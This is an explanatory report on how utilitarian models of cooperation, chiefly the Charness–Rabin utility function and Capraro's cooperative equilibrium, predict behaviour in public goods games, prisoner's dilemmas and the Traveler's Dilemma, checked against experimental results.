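# How well utilitarian models, including the cooperative equilibrium, describe behaviour in social dilemmas

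## What is a social dilemma, and what makes a model of cooperation utilitarian?

Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, gave the classic definition of a social dilemma: each person gets more by defecting (acting in their own interest) than by cooperating, whatever the others do, but all get more if all cooperate than if all defect. One of his examples comes from Eugene, Oregon, where officials asked residents to leave their cars at home during pollution alerts. One car makes no noticeable difference to the air, so each resident is better off driving, but if they all drive, they all breathe more polluted air.

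Researchers study such situations with small games played for money, because a game fixes what each choice costs and what it brings to other people. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2015) describes one such game, played by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Four people receive 10 cents each, and each decides how much to put into a pool without knowing what the others will do. Each then gets whatever they kept, plus half of the whole pool. That half is the marginal return, γ, which is the amount every player, including the contributor, receives per unit contributed.

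Follow a single cent. The giver parts with it and gets half a cent back, so giving costs half a cent. The other three players get half a cent each as well, so the cent has become two cents in the hands of the group. If all four give everything, each goes home with 20 cents. If nobody gives anything, each goes home with 10. A player's earnings in cents, when the others give either everything or nothing, look like this:

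| Others who give everything | Player gives 10 | Player keeps 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 |

In every row, keeping the money earns the player 5 cents more than giving it. The player in the bottom right corner is free riding, which means contributing nothing while sharing in what others provide.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. The only equilibrium here is for nobody to contribute, because anyone who has put money in the pool would gain half a cent for each cent they took back. If everyone gave, for example, any one player could keep their 10 cents and earn 25 cents instead of 20. Game theory therefore predicts that purely selfish players will contribute nothing, and that all four will leave with half of what they would have earned if everyone had given.

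### The other games

The four-person game is one case of the public goods game. In general N players each start with an endowment y, player i contributes an amount x_i, and player i's payoff is

u_i = y − x_i + γ(x_1 + … + x_N), with 1/N < γ < 1.

Because γ is less than 1, each unit a player contributes returns less than one unit to that player. Because γ is greater than 1/N, the same unit returns γN to the group as a whole, which is more than one unit. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns γNy, compared with y if nobody contributes.

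In the two-person prisoner's dilemma a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, larger than c. Two cooperators earn b − c each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses c and the defector gains b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out why defecting wins, by taking the other player's two options in turn. Suppose the other cooperates: b beats b − c. Suppose the other defects: 0 beats −c. Defecting is better either way, or in the jargon it strictly dominates. (Some experimenters fix the four payoffs directly and name them T for the lone defector's temptation, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection and S for the lone cooperator's "sucker" payoff, with T > R > P > S.)

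The N-person prisoner's dilemma extends this to larger groups. Each cooperator still pays c to create b, which the other N − 1 players share equally. With k other people cooperating, a player earns bk/(N − 1) by defecting and bk/(N − 1) − c by cooperating. In a group of eleven with b at 30 cents, one person's cooperation is worth 3 cents to each of the other ten. This game is easily confused with the public goods game, but the difference matters when group size varies. Unlike a contributor to a public good, who gets part of the contribution back, a cooperator in the N-person prisoner's dilemma gets nothing back from his or her own act. Full cooperation is also worth b − c to each player whatever the group size, whereas in the public goods game its value to each player, γNy, grows with the group.

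The economist Kaushik Basu invented the Traveler's Dilemma and describes it in his Scientific American article *The Traveler's Dilemma*. An airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travellers, and a manager who does not know the price has each of them write down a claim. If the claims match, the airline pays each traveller that amount. If they differ, the airline treats the lower claim as the true price and pays both travellers that amount, plus a bonus for the one who claimed less and minus an equal penalty for the one who claimed more.

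Suppose claims can range from 180 to 300 and the bonus and penalty are both 5. If both travellers claim 300, each receives 300. But a traveller who expects the other to claim 300 can claim 299 and receive 304. A traveller who expects a claim of 299 does better by claiming 298, and this undercutting stops only at 180, the lowest claim allowed. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whatever the size of the penalty, as long as undercutting by one is profitable.

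No single claim is best against everything the other traveller might do, so the game fails Dawes's requirement that defecting always pay more. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, drop that requirement. They require only that each person is sometimes tempted not to cooperate, and that all are worse off if all give in. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, define a social dilemma more precisely as a game with one Nash equilibrium and one outcome with the highest total payoff, which every player prefers to the equilibrium. Under this definition, players in all of these games cooperate when they play their part in the outcome with the highest total payoff (give everything, claim 300), and defect when they play their part in the Nash equilibrium (give nothing, claim 180).

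### What people do

People sometimes cooperate in these games. In Barcelo and Capraro's four-person game, the average contribution was 3.92 cents out of 10, and 48 percent of players gave nothing. In their two-person prisoner's dilemma, with a cost of 10 cents and a benefit of 30, 41 percent cooperated. Misreading the rules probably doesn't explain this, because each participant had to say before playing which choice would earn them the most, and anyone who got that or any of three similar questions wrong was excluded.

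These were one-shot games, played once among strangers, so players had nothing to gain from building a reputation or retaliating. In the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, at the RAND Corporation in 1950, the same two people played 100 times and cooperated a fair amount. Goeree and Holt, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, recount John Nash's objection that the players were really playing "one large multi-move game". A selfish player may well cooperate in one round to keep a partner cooperating in the next. Playing only once removes that motive, but it also gives people no chance to learn, so some of what looks like cooperation could be confusion.

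Goeree and Holt's own experiment with the Traveler's Dilemma shows how strongly behaviour depends on the payoffs. Fifty students at the University of Virginia chose a claim between 180 and 300 twice, once with a penalty of 180 and once with a penalty of 5, and played other games in between. The Nash equilibrium is to claim 180 in both cases. With the large penalty, close to 80 percent did so, and the average claim was 201. With the small penalty, roughly the same share claimed 300, and the average was 280. Since the same students made both choices, more than half of them must have claimed 180 with the large penalty and 300 with the small one.

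Confusion does not explain this either. When Goeree, Holt and colleagues had people play a similar game repeatedly with changing partners and a small penalty, claims rose with experience from about 180 to 196, where the maximum was 200. In an experiment that Basu describes in Scientific American, professional game theorists played a version with claims from 2 to 100. Of the 45 who chose a single number, three chose the equilibrium claim of 2 and 33 chose 95 or more.

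However, the Traveler's Dilemma is weaker evidence about motives than the other games. A purely selfish player who expects the other player to claim an amount in the high nineties should also claim high, so high claims may reflect only a good guess about other people. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, a selfish player defects whatever they expect others to do, so such a guess can't justify cooperating.

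A model of cooperation has to explain why people cooperate when they would earn more by defecting, and why they cooperate more under some payoffs than others. Capraro (2013), in *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, thinks this variation undermines the older practice of sorting people into selfish and prosocial types, since the same person may cooperate in one game and defect in the next. He argues that if cooperation rates change with the payoffs, we should be able to calculate them, at least roughly, from the payoffs.

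### The descriptive sense of "utilitarian"

Dawes had already suggested a possible solution to the puzzle. Money payoffs define the dilemma, but people act on their utilities, which include everything they care about in an outcome and can favour a different choice. He remarks that few of us would choose $500 for ourselves and nothing for a friend over $498 each. Someone with this preference may face no dilemma even when the money payoffs favour defecting.

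A utilitarian model, in the sense used here, assumes that people care to some extent about the group's total payoff. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, apply the label to two models. In the Charness–Rabin utility function, a player weighs their own payoff against the group's total. In the cooperative equilibrium, players forecast how the game would go if they formed coalitions and act on the best forecast. Capraro and Barcelo call such models "qualitatively good descriptors" of cooperative behaviour, though this assessment is not neutral, since Capraro devised the cooperative equilibrium.

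Utilitarian models predict what people do, whereas utilitarianism as a moral theory is about what people ought to do, which is whatever brings about the most total well-being. Someone who followed the moral theory in the four-person game, and who counted each cent as equally valuable to everyone, would give all 10 cents, since every cent given turns into two. About half of the players gave nothing. This isn't evidence against the moral theory, which doesn't describe how people actually behave, or against a utilitarian model, which can give the total payoff a small role and predict a good deal of defection.

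### Three standards of fit

The least demanding test of a model is whether it correctly predicts if cooperation will rise, fall or stay the same when a game's payoffs change, such as when the benefit in a prisoner's dilemma or the penalty in the Traveler's Dilemma increases. With only three possible answers, even a bad model will sometimes be right, so one correct prediction is weak evidence. Several correct predictions by the same model across different games are stronger evidence. Capraro and Halpern list six directional regularities, including that contributions to a public good rise with the marginal return.

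A test of level is harder to pass than a test of direction, because the predicted rate of cooperation, or the predicted average contribution, has to come close to the observed one. Barcelo and Capraro concede that the cooperative equilibrium, which passes their tests of direction, is "quantitatively still quite off". Some error is unavoidable for any model based only on payoffs. Capraro cites a prisoner's dilemma in which 58 percent cooperated under one description of the game and 65 percent under another, with the payoffs unchanged, so a single prediction cannot match both. The observed figures also need checking. Capraro gives the average claim in Goeree and Holt's small-penalty game as 295, but their paper gives 280.

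A model can correctly predict how much people cooperate without predicting whether cooperation will rise or fall. For example, a model that always predicted 41 percent cooperation would be exactly right about one prisoner's dilemma but would miss every change in the cooperation rate.

A model may also predict the average correctly without describing how individuals behave. An average contribution of about 4 cents could come from a group in which everyone gives 4, or from one in which four people in ten give everything and the rest give nothing. According to Capraro and Halpern, real contributions typically cluster at nothing, half and everything, so a model in which each player gives 39 percent could fit the average while describing hardly anyone. Capraro claims only to predict population averages, on the grounds that cooperation also varies with age, culture, family history and many other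 factors that are not part of the payoffs.

A model's success is also stronger evidence if the model could easily have failed. Suppose a model gives each person a weight on the group's total payoff, and researchers estimate the weights from the data. If 41 percent of people cooperate, they will estimate that 41 percent have a high enough weight. If 70 percent had cooperated, the model would have fitted just as well. Researchers can test the model only by using the same weights to predict behaviour in another game. A model without free parameters makes one prediction for each game from the payoffs alone, so the first experiment can contradict it.

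Capraro goes further and calls models with free parameters "not predictive, but descriptive". This seems too strong. Quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players make random errors but make costly ones less often, has a free parameter, but no value of it allows more than 50 percent cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Capraro and Halpern point to an experiment with a benefit ten times the cost in which close to 80 percent cooperated, which refutes the model for this game. By contrast, the economists Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a model whose players care about their own payoff and their share of the total. It specifies so little about how players weigh the two that Capraro and Halpern could easily fit each of four social dilemmas separately, though they found no single version that fitted all four. How predictive a model is depends on how many results it rules out, and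 the number of parameters is only a rough guide to that.

A model with no free parameters still involves choices. The cooperative equilibrium needs a formula for the chance that a player abandons the common plan, and Capraro says that there are many ways to build one and that he took one that seemed natural. If that formula had predicted behaviour badly, he could have tried another. This leaves some freedom, though less than a fitted weight allows, because the formula has to stay the same from game to game.

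## How does concern for the group's total payoff predict cooperation?

The Charness–Rabin utility function has weights that researchers must fit to data. The economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin fitted theirs to simple choices about dividing money. *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002) describes 29 small games that 467 people, most of them students, played in Barcelona and Berkeley. In the simplest games, one person chooses between two ways of splitting money with an anonymous stranger, who has no say.

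In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who cooperates with a cooperator raises the total payoff, narrows the gap between the players and helps the one who would otherwise have had less. Earlier economists had explained this cooperation as a dislike of unequal payoffs, but we can't tell from the choice alone which of the three effects the person wanted.

Charness and Rabin therefore offered choices in which these goals conflict. In one, the chooser could take 400 for each player, or 375 for themselves and 750 for the stranger. (A hundred units were worth about 70 cents in Barcelona and a dollar in Berkeley.) The second option costs the chooser 25 and leaves them well behind the stranger, but adds 325 to the total. Of the 80 people who faced this choice, 39 took the second option.

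Where choosers had nothing at stake, Charness and Rabin attribute about 70 percent of choices to a wish to raise everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, another 20 percent to a dislike of differences, and 10 percent to a wish to come out ahead. Two of the three-person games show that the 70 percent reflects more than concern for the total. In both, the chooser divided money between two other people and received the same undisclosed amount either way. When the options were 400 each or 750 and 375, 13 of 24 choosers took the larger total. When the options were 400 each or 1200 and nothing, only 4 of 22 did, although the second option added even more to the total.

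The full utility function has a place for both concerns. If π_i is player i's payoff, then player i's utility is

V_i = (1 − w)π_i + w[δ · min(π_1, …, π_N) + (1 − δ)(π_1 + … + π_N)].

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the player cares about the group relative to themselves. The second weight, δ, also between 0 and 1, divides that concern between the lowest payoff in the group and the group's total. When δ is 1, only the lowest payoff counts, and when δ is 0, only the total does.

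Charness and Rabin also add a term for how others behave, because people cared much less about someone who had just acted selfishly. In one version of the 375-and-750 choice, the stranger had first turned down 550 for each player, leaving the chooser two worse options. The share willing to give up 25 fell from 48 percent to 7 percent in Barcelona, and from 50 percent to 18 percent in Berkeley. Players who choose simultaneously in a one-shot game have no earlier move to resent, so the function without this term is a reasonable starting point.

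### The one-parameter version

Barcelo and Capraro set δ to 0, so that only the total remains:

U_i = (1 − w)π_i + w(π_1 + … + π_N).

A player's own payoff is part of the total, so it appears twice. Collecting the terms gives U_i = π_i + w × (everyone else's payoffs). The group weight is therefore a price. A player with a w of 0.25 will give up as much as 25 cents for others to receive a dollar between them, and the rule for any choice is to make the sacrifice when

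w ≥ (cost to the player) / (gain to all the others).

This rule gives the weight that each of Charness and Rabin's two-person choices required:

| Chooser gives up | Stranger gains | Result (chooser, stranger) | w needed | Share who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 400, 750 | 0 | 69% |
| 25 | 350 | 375, 750 | 0.07 | 49% |
| 100 | 400 | 500, 700 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 100 | 400 | 600, 600 | 0.25 | 73% |
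| 400 | 400 | 400, 400 | 1 | 22% |

The third and fourth rows are hard to explain with a single weight. The cost and the gain are the same, but more than twice as many people made the sacrifice when it left them level with the stranger as when it left them behind. One group played in Barcelona and the other in Berkeley, but location probably doesn't explain the difference, since players in the two cities responded nearly identically to the choice in the second row. In the last row, 22 percent of players gave away half their money, although even a player with a w of 1 would be indifferent.

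The one-parameter version fits another of the three-person games even worse. The chooser could have 575 for each of the three players, or 600 for themselves with 900 and 300 for the others. The equal split gives the chooser 25 less and the group 75 less, so the model cannot predict that choice for any value of w between 0 and 1. Thirteen of 24 people chose it, which is easily explained by concern for the person who would have received 300.

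When Charness and Rabin fitted one weight to all the two-person choices, it was equivalent to a w of about 0.27. The fit improved greatly when they allowed separate weights for a stranger who has less than the chooser and a stranger who has more. The first was equivalent to a w of about 0.73 and the second was practically zero. The 49 percent who gave up 25 to enrich a richer stranger are weaker evidence of concern for the total than they appear. The fitted model allows for mistakes, which are more frequent when they lose the chooser little, and it predicts that someone with no such concern would make this sacrifice about 40 percent of the time.

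### When such a player cooperates

The one-parameter version is wrong in some of these details, but it makes clear predictions about social dilemmas. In the two-person prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates when w is at least c/b, the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the other player. If cooperating costs 10 cents and gives the other player 30, the player cooperates when w is at least one third.

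In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, the other players still gain b in total when one player cooperates, so the threshold is again c/b, regardless of group size. Barcelo and Capraro reach the same threshold, although their printed proof mistakenly multiplies the payoff from full cooperation by N − 1 instead of N to get the group's total.

In the public goods game, contributing one unit costs the player 1 − γ and brings the others γ(N − 1) between them, so the player contributes when

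w ≥ (1 − γ) / (γ(N − 1)).

If the marginal return is 0.5, a contributor in a group of four loses half a cent on each cent contributed, while the others gain 1.5 cents between them. The weight w on others' payoffs must therefore reach 0.33 for contributing to be worthwhile. In a group of forty, the contributor's loss is the same but the others gain 19.5 cents, so w need only reach 0.026. Under this model, someone who would pay only 3 cents to give a stranger a dollar should contribute everything in the group of forty.

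The small-group threshold is one third in both of Barcelo and Capraro's games, so the model predicts the same rate of cooperation in each if the two groups of players had the same spread of weights. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41 percent of players cooperated, while 31 percent gave everything in the four-person public goods game. With only 62 and 75 players in the two experiments, this difference could easily be due to chance. The results are therefore consistent with the model, but samples this small could also be consistent with a fairly inaccurate one.

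The model can't easily explain why about a fifth of the players in the public goods game gave only part of their endowment. The game is linear, so each additional cent costs the giver as much, and brings the others as much, as the first. A player whose w is above the threshold should therefore give the whole endowment, and one below it should give nothing. Only a player exactly at the threshold is indifferent among all possible contributions.

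Linearity also makes other people's choices irrelevant to the player's decision, because their contributions add the same amount to everyone's payoff whether or not the player contributes. A player with a w of 0.4 should cooperate in both small games even if certain that everyone else will defect. This prediction fits badly with the behaviour of the many people who contribute more when others do. In the Traveler's Dilemma, however, the best claim depends on the other player's claim. With a penalty of 5, a player with a w of 0.5 does best to claim 299 against a claim of 300, but 249 against a claim of 250.

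Restoring the concern for the worst-off person makes expectations matter in the prisoner's dilemma as well. If the other player cooperates, defecting leaves that player with the lowest payoff, at −c. If the other player defects, it is the cooperator who ends up at −c. Working through the full function gives two thresholds:

- if the other player cooperates, w ≥ c / (b + δc);
- if the other player defects, w ≥ c / ((1 − δ)b).

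When the benefit is three times the cost and δ is 0.5, a player needs a w of at least 0.29 to cooperate with someone they expect to cooperate, and at least 0.67 to cooperate with someone they expect to defect. A player with a w of 0.5 would therefore cooperate only if they expected the other person to cooperate. This player is more believable, but the model now needs two weights and a belief about the other person instead of just one weight.

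### The total or the average?

The threshold is very low in large groups because the formula uses the sum of the payoffs. Charness and Rabin use the sum, as do Barcelo and Capraro. A player might instead weigh their own payoff against the group's average. Neither pair works out the threshold for that case, but the steps are the same as before.

Under the average version, contributing one unit to a public good still costs the player 1 − γ. It raises the average payoff by γ − 1/N. The player contributes when (1 − w)(1 − γ) is no more than w(γ − 1/N), which simplifies to

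w ≥ (1 − γ) / (1 − 1/N).

In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs c and raises the average by (b − c)/N, so the condition becomes

w ≥ cN / (cN + b − c).

The thresholds with a marginal return of 0.5 and a benefit three times the cost are then:

| Game | Players | w needed, total | w needed, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Public goods game | 40 | 0.026 | 0.51 |
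| N-person prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| N-person prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

If people care about the group's total payoff, a larger group makes contributing to a public good far more attractive but doesn't change the incentive to cooperate in the N-person prisoner's dilemma. If they care about the average payoff instead, a larger group makes contributing only slightly more attractive and makes cooperation in the N-person prisoner's dilemma much harder. A weight below 0.5 on the average payoff is not enough to make people contribute to the public good, however large the group is.

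In a group of fixed size, it doesn't matter whether the model puts weight on the group's average payoff or on its total. In a group of four, for example, a weight of 0.67 on the average produces the same behaviour as a weight of 0.33 on the total. The predictions differ when the same person moves to a larger group. Suppose someone would pay 60 cents for three strangers to receive a dollar each. With a fixed weight on the total, this person would pay $7.80 for thirty-nine strangers to receive a dollar each, but with a fixed weight on the average they would pay 95 cents.

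Neither figure is obviously right. The first assumes that concern for strangers adds up without limit, and the second assumes that it hardly grows at all. The distribution experiments can't show which is more accurate, because their groups have only two or three members. The one-parameter model predicts that large groups will contribute heavily to a public good because Charness and Rabin chose to write concern for others as a sum. When they did so, no one had observed people adding up their concern over forty strangers.

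### How much weight people give the total

Whichever version is right, the model assumes that people care about how much others receive in total, not only how evenly it is divided. Engelmann and Strobel tested this in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004) with economics students in Berlin, who each chose one of three ways to divide money among three people. In one treatment, the chooser always received 4 German marks, the lowest payoff, and could give the other two people 14 and 5, 11 and 6, or 8 and 7. Since the lowest payoff never changed, concern for the worst-off person could not affect the choice. Eighteen of 30 students chose the division with the largest total, and 10 chose the most equal one, which had the smallest total.

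Some of the students also paid for the larger total. In another treatment, they could keep 9 marks while the others received 10 and 1, keep 7 while the others received 16 and 5, or choose an option in between. The most generous choice requires a w of at least 0.2, and 23 of 30 students made it. That choice also gave the poorest person the most, so concern for the total and concern for the poorest both favoured it. When the two motives conflicted, the students divided. In a treatment where the chooser was the richest of the three, 16 of 30 chose the smallest total, most likely because it gave the poorest person the most.

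Economics students may not be typical. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, repeated the treatment in which the chooser always received 4. Among Munich students of economics and business, 58 percent chose the largest total, much as in Berlin. Among students of other subjects, 25 percent chose the largest total and 54 percent chose the smallest, which was the most equal division. In Zurich, law students, medical students and bank employees without a degree also preferred the most equal division. The experiment doesn't show whether people who choose to study economics already care more about the total or learn to in their first lectures.

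Fehr and colleagues also doubt that the weight carries over from dividing money to playing against someone. In a further experiment, economics students played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Afterwards, the share choosing the largest total was 15 percentage points lower in the treatment just described and 25 points lower in a similar one. A social dilemma is also a game between people whose interests partly conflict, so if playing such a game lowers the weight, weights from distribution experiments will predict too much cooperation.

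A later experiment measured the weight more directly. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, had 174 Swiss students make a long series of two-person choices and let a statistical procedure sort them into types. The estimates are prices for giving the other person a dollar, so they can stand next to the thresholds for w:

| Type | Share of students | Would pay when ahead | Would pay when behind |
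|---|---|---|---|
| Strong altruists | about 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
| Moderate altruists | about 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | nothing significant | 78 cents to *remove* a dollar |

By these estimates, the moderate altruists would defect in a prisoner's dilemma with a benefit three times the cost, where the threshold is 33 cents per dollar. The strong altruists would cooperate if they expected the other player to cooperate, because defecting would put them ahead, and they care most about the other player's payoff when they are ahead. If they expected defection, cooperating would put them behind, where they would give up only 19 cents per dollar, which is below the threshold. So at most about 40 percent would cooperate. That is close to the 41 percent in Barcelo and Capraro's experiment, but the agreement may be luck. The estimates come from Swiss students,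 while the players in the experiment were American online workers, and the figures match only if nearly all the strong altruists are fairly optimistic that the other player will cooperate.

The same estimates give a much more extreme prediction for a public good with forty players. Both altruistic types would pay more than 2.6 cents to give another person a dollar, even when they have less than that person. If they cared as much about each of thirty-nine strangers as they did about one, nine in ten students should contribute everything.

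The largest departure from a concern for the total appears outside universities. In *The Missing Type*, Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024) gave twelve money-dividing tasks to 815 people representative of the adult Swiss population and to 65 students. Some tasks let people pay to raise the other person's payoff, and others let them pay to lower it. The students fell into a selfish group and an altruistic group of roughly equal size. In the general population, 34 percent were altruistic and 15 percent selfish, but 51 percent mostly equalised payoffs. This last group would pay to help someone with less and to take money from someone with more. Paying to take money leaves both people with less, so w would have to be negative to fit that choice.

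This doesn't mean that half of the population would defect in a social dilemma, because someone who dislikes being ahead has a reason not to exploit a cooperator and may cooperate as readily as a player with a high w. But if such people are common, a group weight estimated from their cooperation in one dilemma partly measures their dislike of inequality, and may not predict their choices in a dilemma where raising the total payoff increases inequality.

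## How does the cooperative equilibrium predict cooperation from payoffs alone?

Unlike the Charness–Rabin model, the cooperative equilibrium has no weight to measure. Capraro assumes that players care about their own earnings, forecast what they would earn under each way of forming coalitions, and act on the highest forecast. Two players have only two arrangements to consider: a selfish plan, in which each pursues their own interest, and a joint plan, in which they act as a team to maximise their total payoff.

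### A worked example

Capraro illustrates the procedure with a prisoner's dilemma that pays a player these amounts, in cents:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 15 | 0 |
| Player defects | 20 | 5 |

The selfish plan is easy to value. Both players defect, which is the Nash equilibrium, and each can count on 5 cents.

Under the joint plan both cooperate and earn 15 cents each, but either of them might leave it. Capraro estimates how likely this is by comparing what a player could gain by leaving with what they could lose. Someone who defects while the other cooperates gets 20 cents instead of 15, a gain of 5. If the other player has the same idea, both end up with 5 cents, a loss of 10. The leaving probability τ is the gain divided by the gain and loss together:

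τ = 5 / (5 + 10) = 1/3.

A player who keeps to the joint plan earns 15 cents if the other player does the same and nothing if the other defects. The forecast for the joint plan is therefore 2/3 × 15 + 1/3 × 0 = 10 cents.

The joint plan's forecast of 10 cents beats the selfish plan's 5 cents, so the players follow the joint plan. They then consider only combinations of strategies that give each of them at least 10 cents on average. A strategy can be any probability of cooperating, so following the joint plan doesn't mean that both cooperate for certain. The cooperative equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium of this restricted game.

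If both players cooperate with probability λ, each earns 5 + 10λ cents on average, which reaches the minimum of 10 cents when λ is one half. Since cooperating costs money, each player would like to cooperate only as much as is needed to reach that minimum. The model therefore predicts that each player cooperates with probability one half or, for a population, that half of the people cooperate.

The prediction depends heavily on the restriction to outcomes worth at least 10 cents. If both players cooperate half the time and one switches to always defecting, that player's average rises from 10 cents to 12.5, while the other's falls to 2.5. Nothing in the original game prevents this switch, so the cooperative equilibrium is not a Nash equilibrium of that game. Only the restriction prevents it, by ruling out any outcome that leaves the other player below 10 cents. Capraro describes the restriction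 as "a tacit binding between the players" and assumes that each knows the other is reasoning in the same way. He thinks this is a realistic picture of how people think, but he offers no separate evidence for it, and strangers who play once cannot enforce a tacit agreement.

The players also forecast each other's behaviour incorrectly. They expect each other to defect one time in three, but the model predicts that they will defect one time in two. Someone who always cooperated with such players would earn 7.5 cents on average instead of the forecast 10. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, players' expectations of each other are correct. Capraro calls τ a "prior" probability, which suggests a first guess that players make from the payoffs and never revise.

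### Any cost and benefit

The example is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 5 cents and gives the other player 15, with 5 cents added to every payoff. The same steps work for any cost c and benefit b. A player who leaves the joint plan gains c if the other stays, and loses b − c if both leave, so τ = c/b. Keeping to the joint plan pays b − c if the other player stays and −c if not. The forecast is

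(1 − c/b)(b − c) + (c/b)(−c) = b − 2c.

Mutual defection pays nothing in this version, so the joint plan has the better forecast only when b is more than twice c. If both players cooperate with probability λ, each earns λ(b − c) on average. Setting this equal to the forecast gives the predicted rate of cooperation:

λ = (b − 2c) / (b − c), or zero if b/c is 2 or less.

| Benefit divided by cost | τ | Predicted cooperation |
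|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0.50 or more | 0% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 89% |

The model's prediction at the top of this table is the easiest to disprove. When the benefit is one and a half times the cost, the model predicts that nobody will cooperate, even though two cooperators still do better than two defectors. Further down, each increase in the benefit adds less to predicted cooperation, which approaches 100 percent without reaching it.

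Rong and Halpern (2014), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, use the same name for a different concept. They start from the most a player could earn if the other always responded selfishly. In a prisoner's dilemma that is the payoff from mutual defection, because the selfish response is always to defect. They then look for the outcome that raises both players' payoffs furthest above this level. In the prisoner's dilemma, this predicts mutual cooperation with certainty whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, even slightly. Capraro (2013), in the longer working paper *A Solution Concept for Games with Altruism and Cooperation*, objects that this is too rigid, because real cooperation rates lie between zero and 100%. In this report, "cooperative equilibrium" always means Capraro's concept.

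### The Traveler's Dilemma

The procedure also covers games with more than two options. In the Traveler's Dilemma with claims from 180 to 300 and a penalty of 5, the selfish plan is worth 180 and the joint plan is for both travellers to claim 300. A traveller who leaves the joint plan gains the most, 4, by claiming 299. If the other traveller anticipates this and claims 298, the first gets 293, which is 7 less than under the joint plan. So τ = 4/(4 + 7) = 4/11.

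For the traveller who stays at 300, Capraro takes the worst case. The lowest claim that leaves the other traveller no worse off than under the joint plan is 295, and against that claim the loyal traveller gets 290. The forecast is 7/11 × 300 + 4/11 × 290, or about 296.4, and Capraro finds that the equilibrium mixes claims of 296 and 297. For any penalty q up to 120, the forecast is

300 − 2q(q − 1)/(2q + 1),

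which falls as the penalty rises. Just above that point the joint plan becomes worth less than 180. With a penalty of 180 its forecast is about 151, and the model predicts that both travellers will claim 180.

These figures depend on a detail that Capraro leaves unresolved. His definition of the possible loss allows the other traveller to respond with *any* claim that leaves them no worse off than staying at 300 would, but his calculation uses only the best response, 298. Against a claim of 299, the other traveller could go as low as 289, which would make the loss 16 instead of 7. Following the definition gives a τ of 1/5 and a forecast of 298 for the small penalty. For the large penalty, the forecast becomes 188, just high enough to favour the joint plan, so the model no longer predicts claims of exactly 180. The prediction still falls steeply as the penalty rises, but its exact value depends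 on whether one follows the definition or the worked examples, even though the model has no free parameters. The two agree in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game.

### More than two players

With N players there are many possible coalitions, but Capraro reports that in these games no partial coalition has a better forecast than full cooperation, so only the selfish plan and the joint plan need to be compared. Barcelo and Capraro worked out the result for the public goods game and the N-person prisoner's dilemma. A player who keeps to the joint plan depends on the other N − 1 players doing the same. If each of them independently leaves with probability τ, they all stay with probability (1 − τ)^(N−1).

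Their Theorem 1 concerns the public goods game with an endowment of 1. Leaving the joint plan gains a player 1 − γ if everyone else stays, and loses γN − 1 if everyone else leaves too. Hence

τ = (1 − γ) / (γ(N − 1)).

Writing q for the chance that all the others stay, the forecast is v = γNq + γ(1 − q), and each player contributes the share

(v − 1) / (γN − 1),

or nothing if this is negative. Theorem 2 concerns the N-person prisoner's dilemma, where τ = c/b, as with two players. The forecast is v = (b − c)q − c(1 − q), and players cooperate with probability v/(b − c), or never if this is negative.

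Although the theorems look different, they contain the same formula. If c stands for the net cost of contributing one unit to the public good, 1 − γ, and b for what that unit brings the others, γ(N − 1), then τ is c/b in both games, and both theorems reduce to

predicted cooperation = [(1 − τ)^(N−1) − τ] / (1 − τ), or zero if this is negative.

The prediction therefore depends only on the leaving probability and the number of players. People cooperate only if the chance that *everyone* else stays is greater than the chance that any one person leaves.

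In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, τ does not change with group size, so each extra player makes it less likely that everyone will stay. When the benefit is three times the cost, the model predicts 50 percent cooperation with two players, 17 percent with three, and none with four or more. With a higher benefit, predicted cooperation still falls to zero, but only in larger groups. When the benefit is ten times the cost, it is 89 percent in pairs and 28 percent in groups of eleven, and it reaches zero at twenty-three players.

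In the public goods game, each person becomes less likely to leave as the group grows, because full cooperation is worth more and there is more to lose. The expected number of people who leave is (N − 1)τ, which equals (1 − γ)/γ whatever the group size. With a marginal return of 0.5, that is one person, whether the group has ten members or a thousand. The chance that nobody leaves can be written as

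(1 − [(1 − γ)/γ] / (N − 1))^(N−1),

which approaches exp(−(1 − γ)/γ) as N grows. Since τ itself shrinks to zero, predicted contributions approach the same limit. With a marginal return of 0.5, players contribute nothing in a group of four, 9 percent of their endowment in a group of five and 26 percent in a group of ten, but never more than 37 percent however large the group becomes. The limit is 78 percent for a marginal return of 0.8, and less than 2 percent for a marginal return of 0.2.

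In his earlier working paper, Capraro gives the same formula for τ but wrongly says that the model predicts smaller contributions in larger groups. To account for experiments in which large groups contributed more, he suggested that people might treat a very small chance of someone leaving as no chance at all. Theorem 1 shows that this extra assumption is unnecessary.

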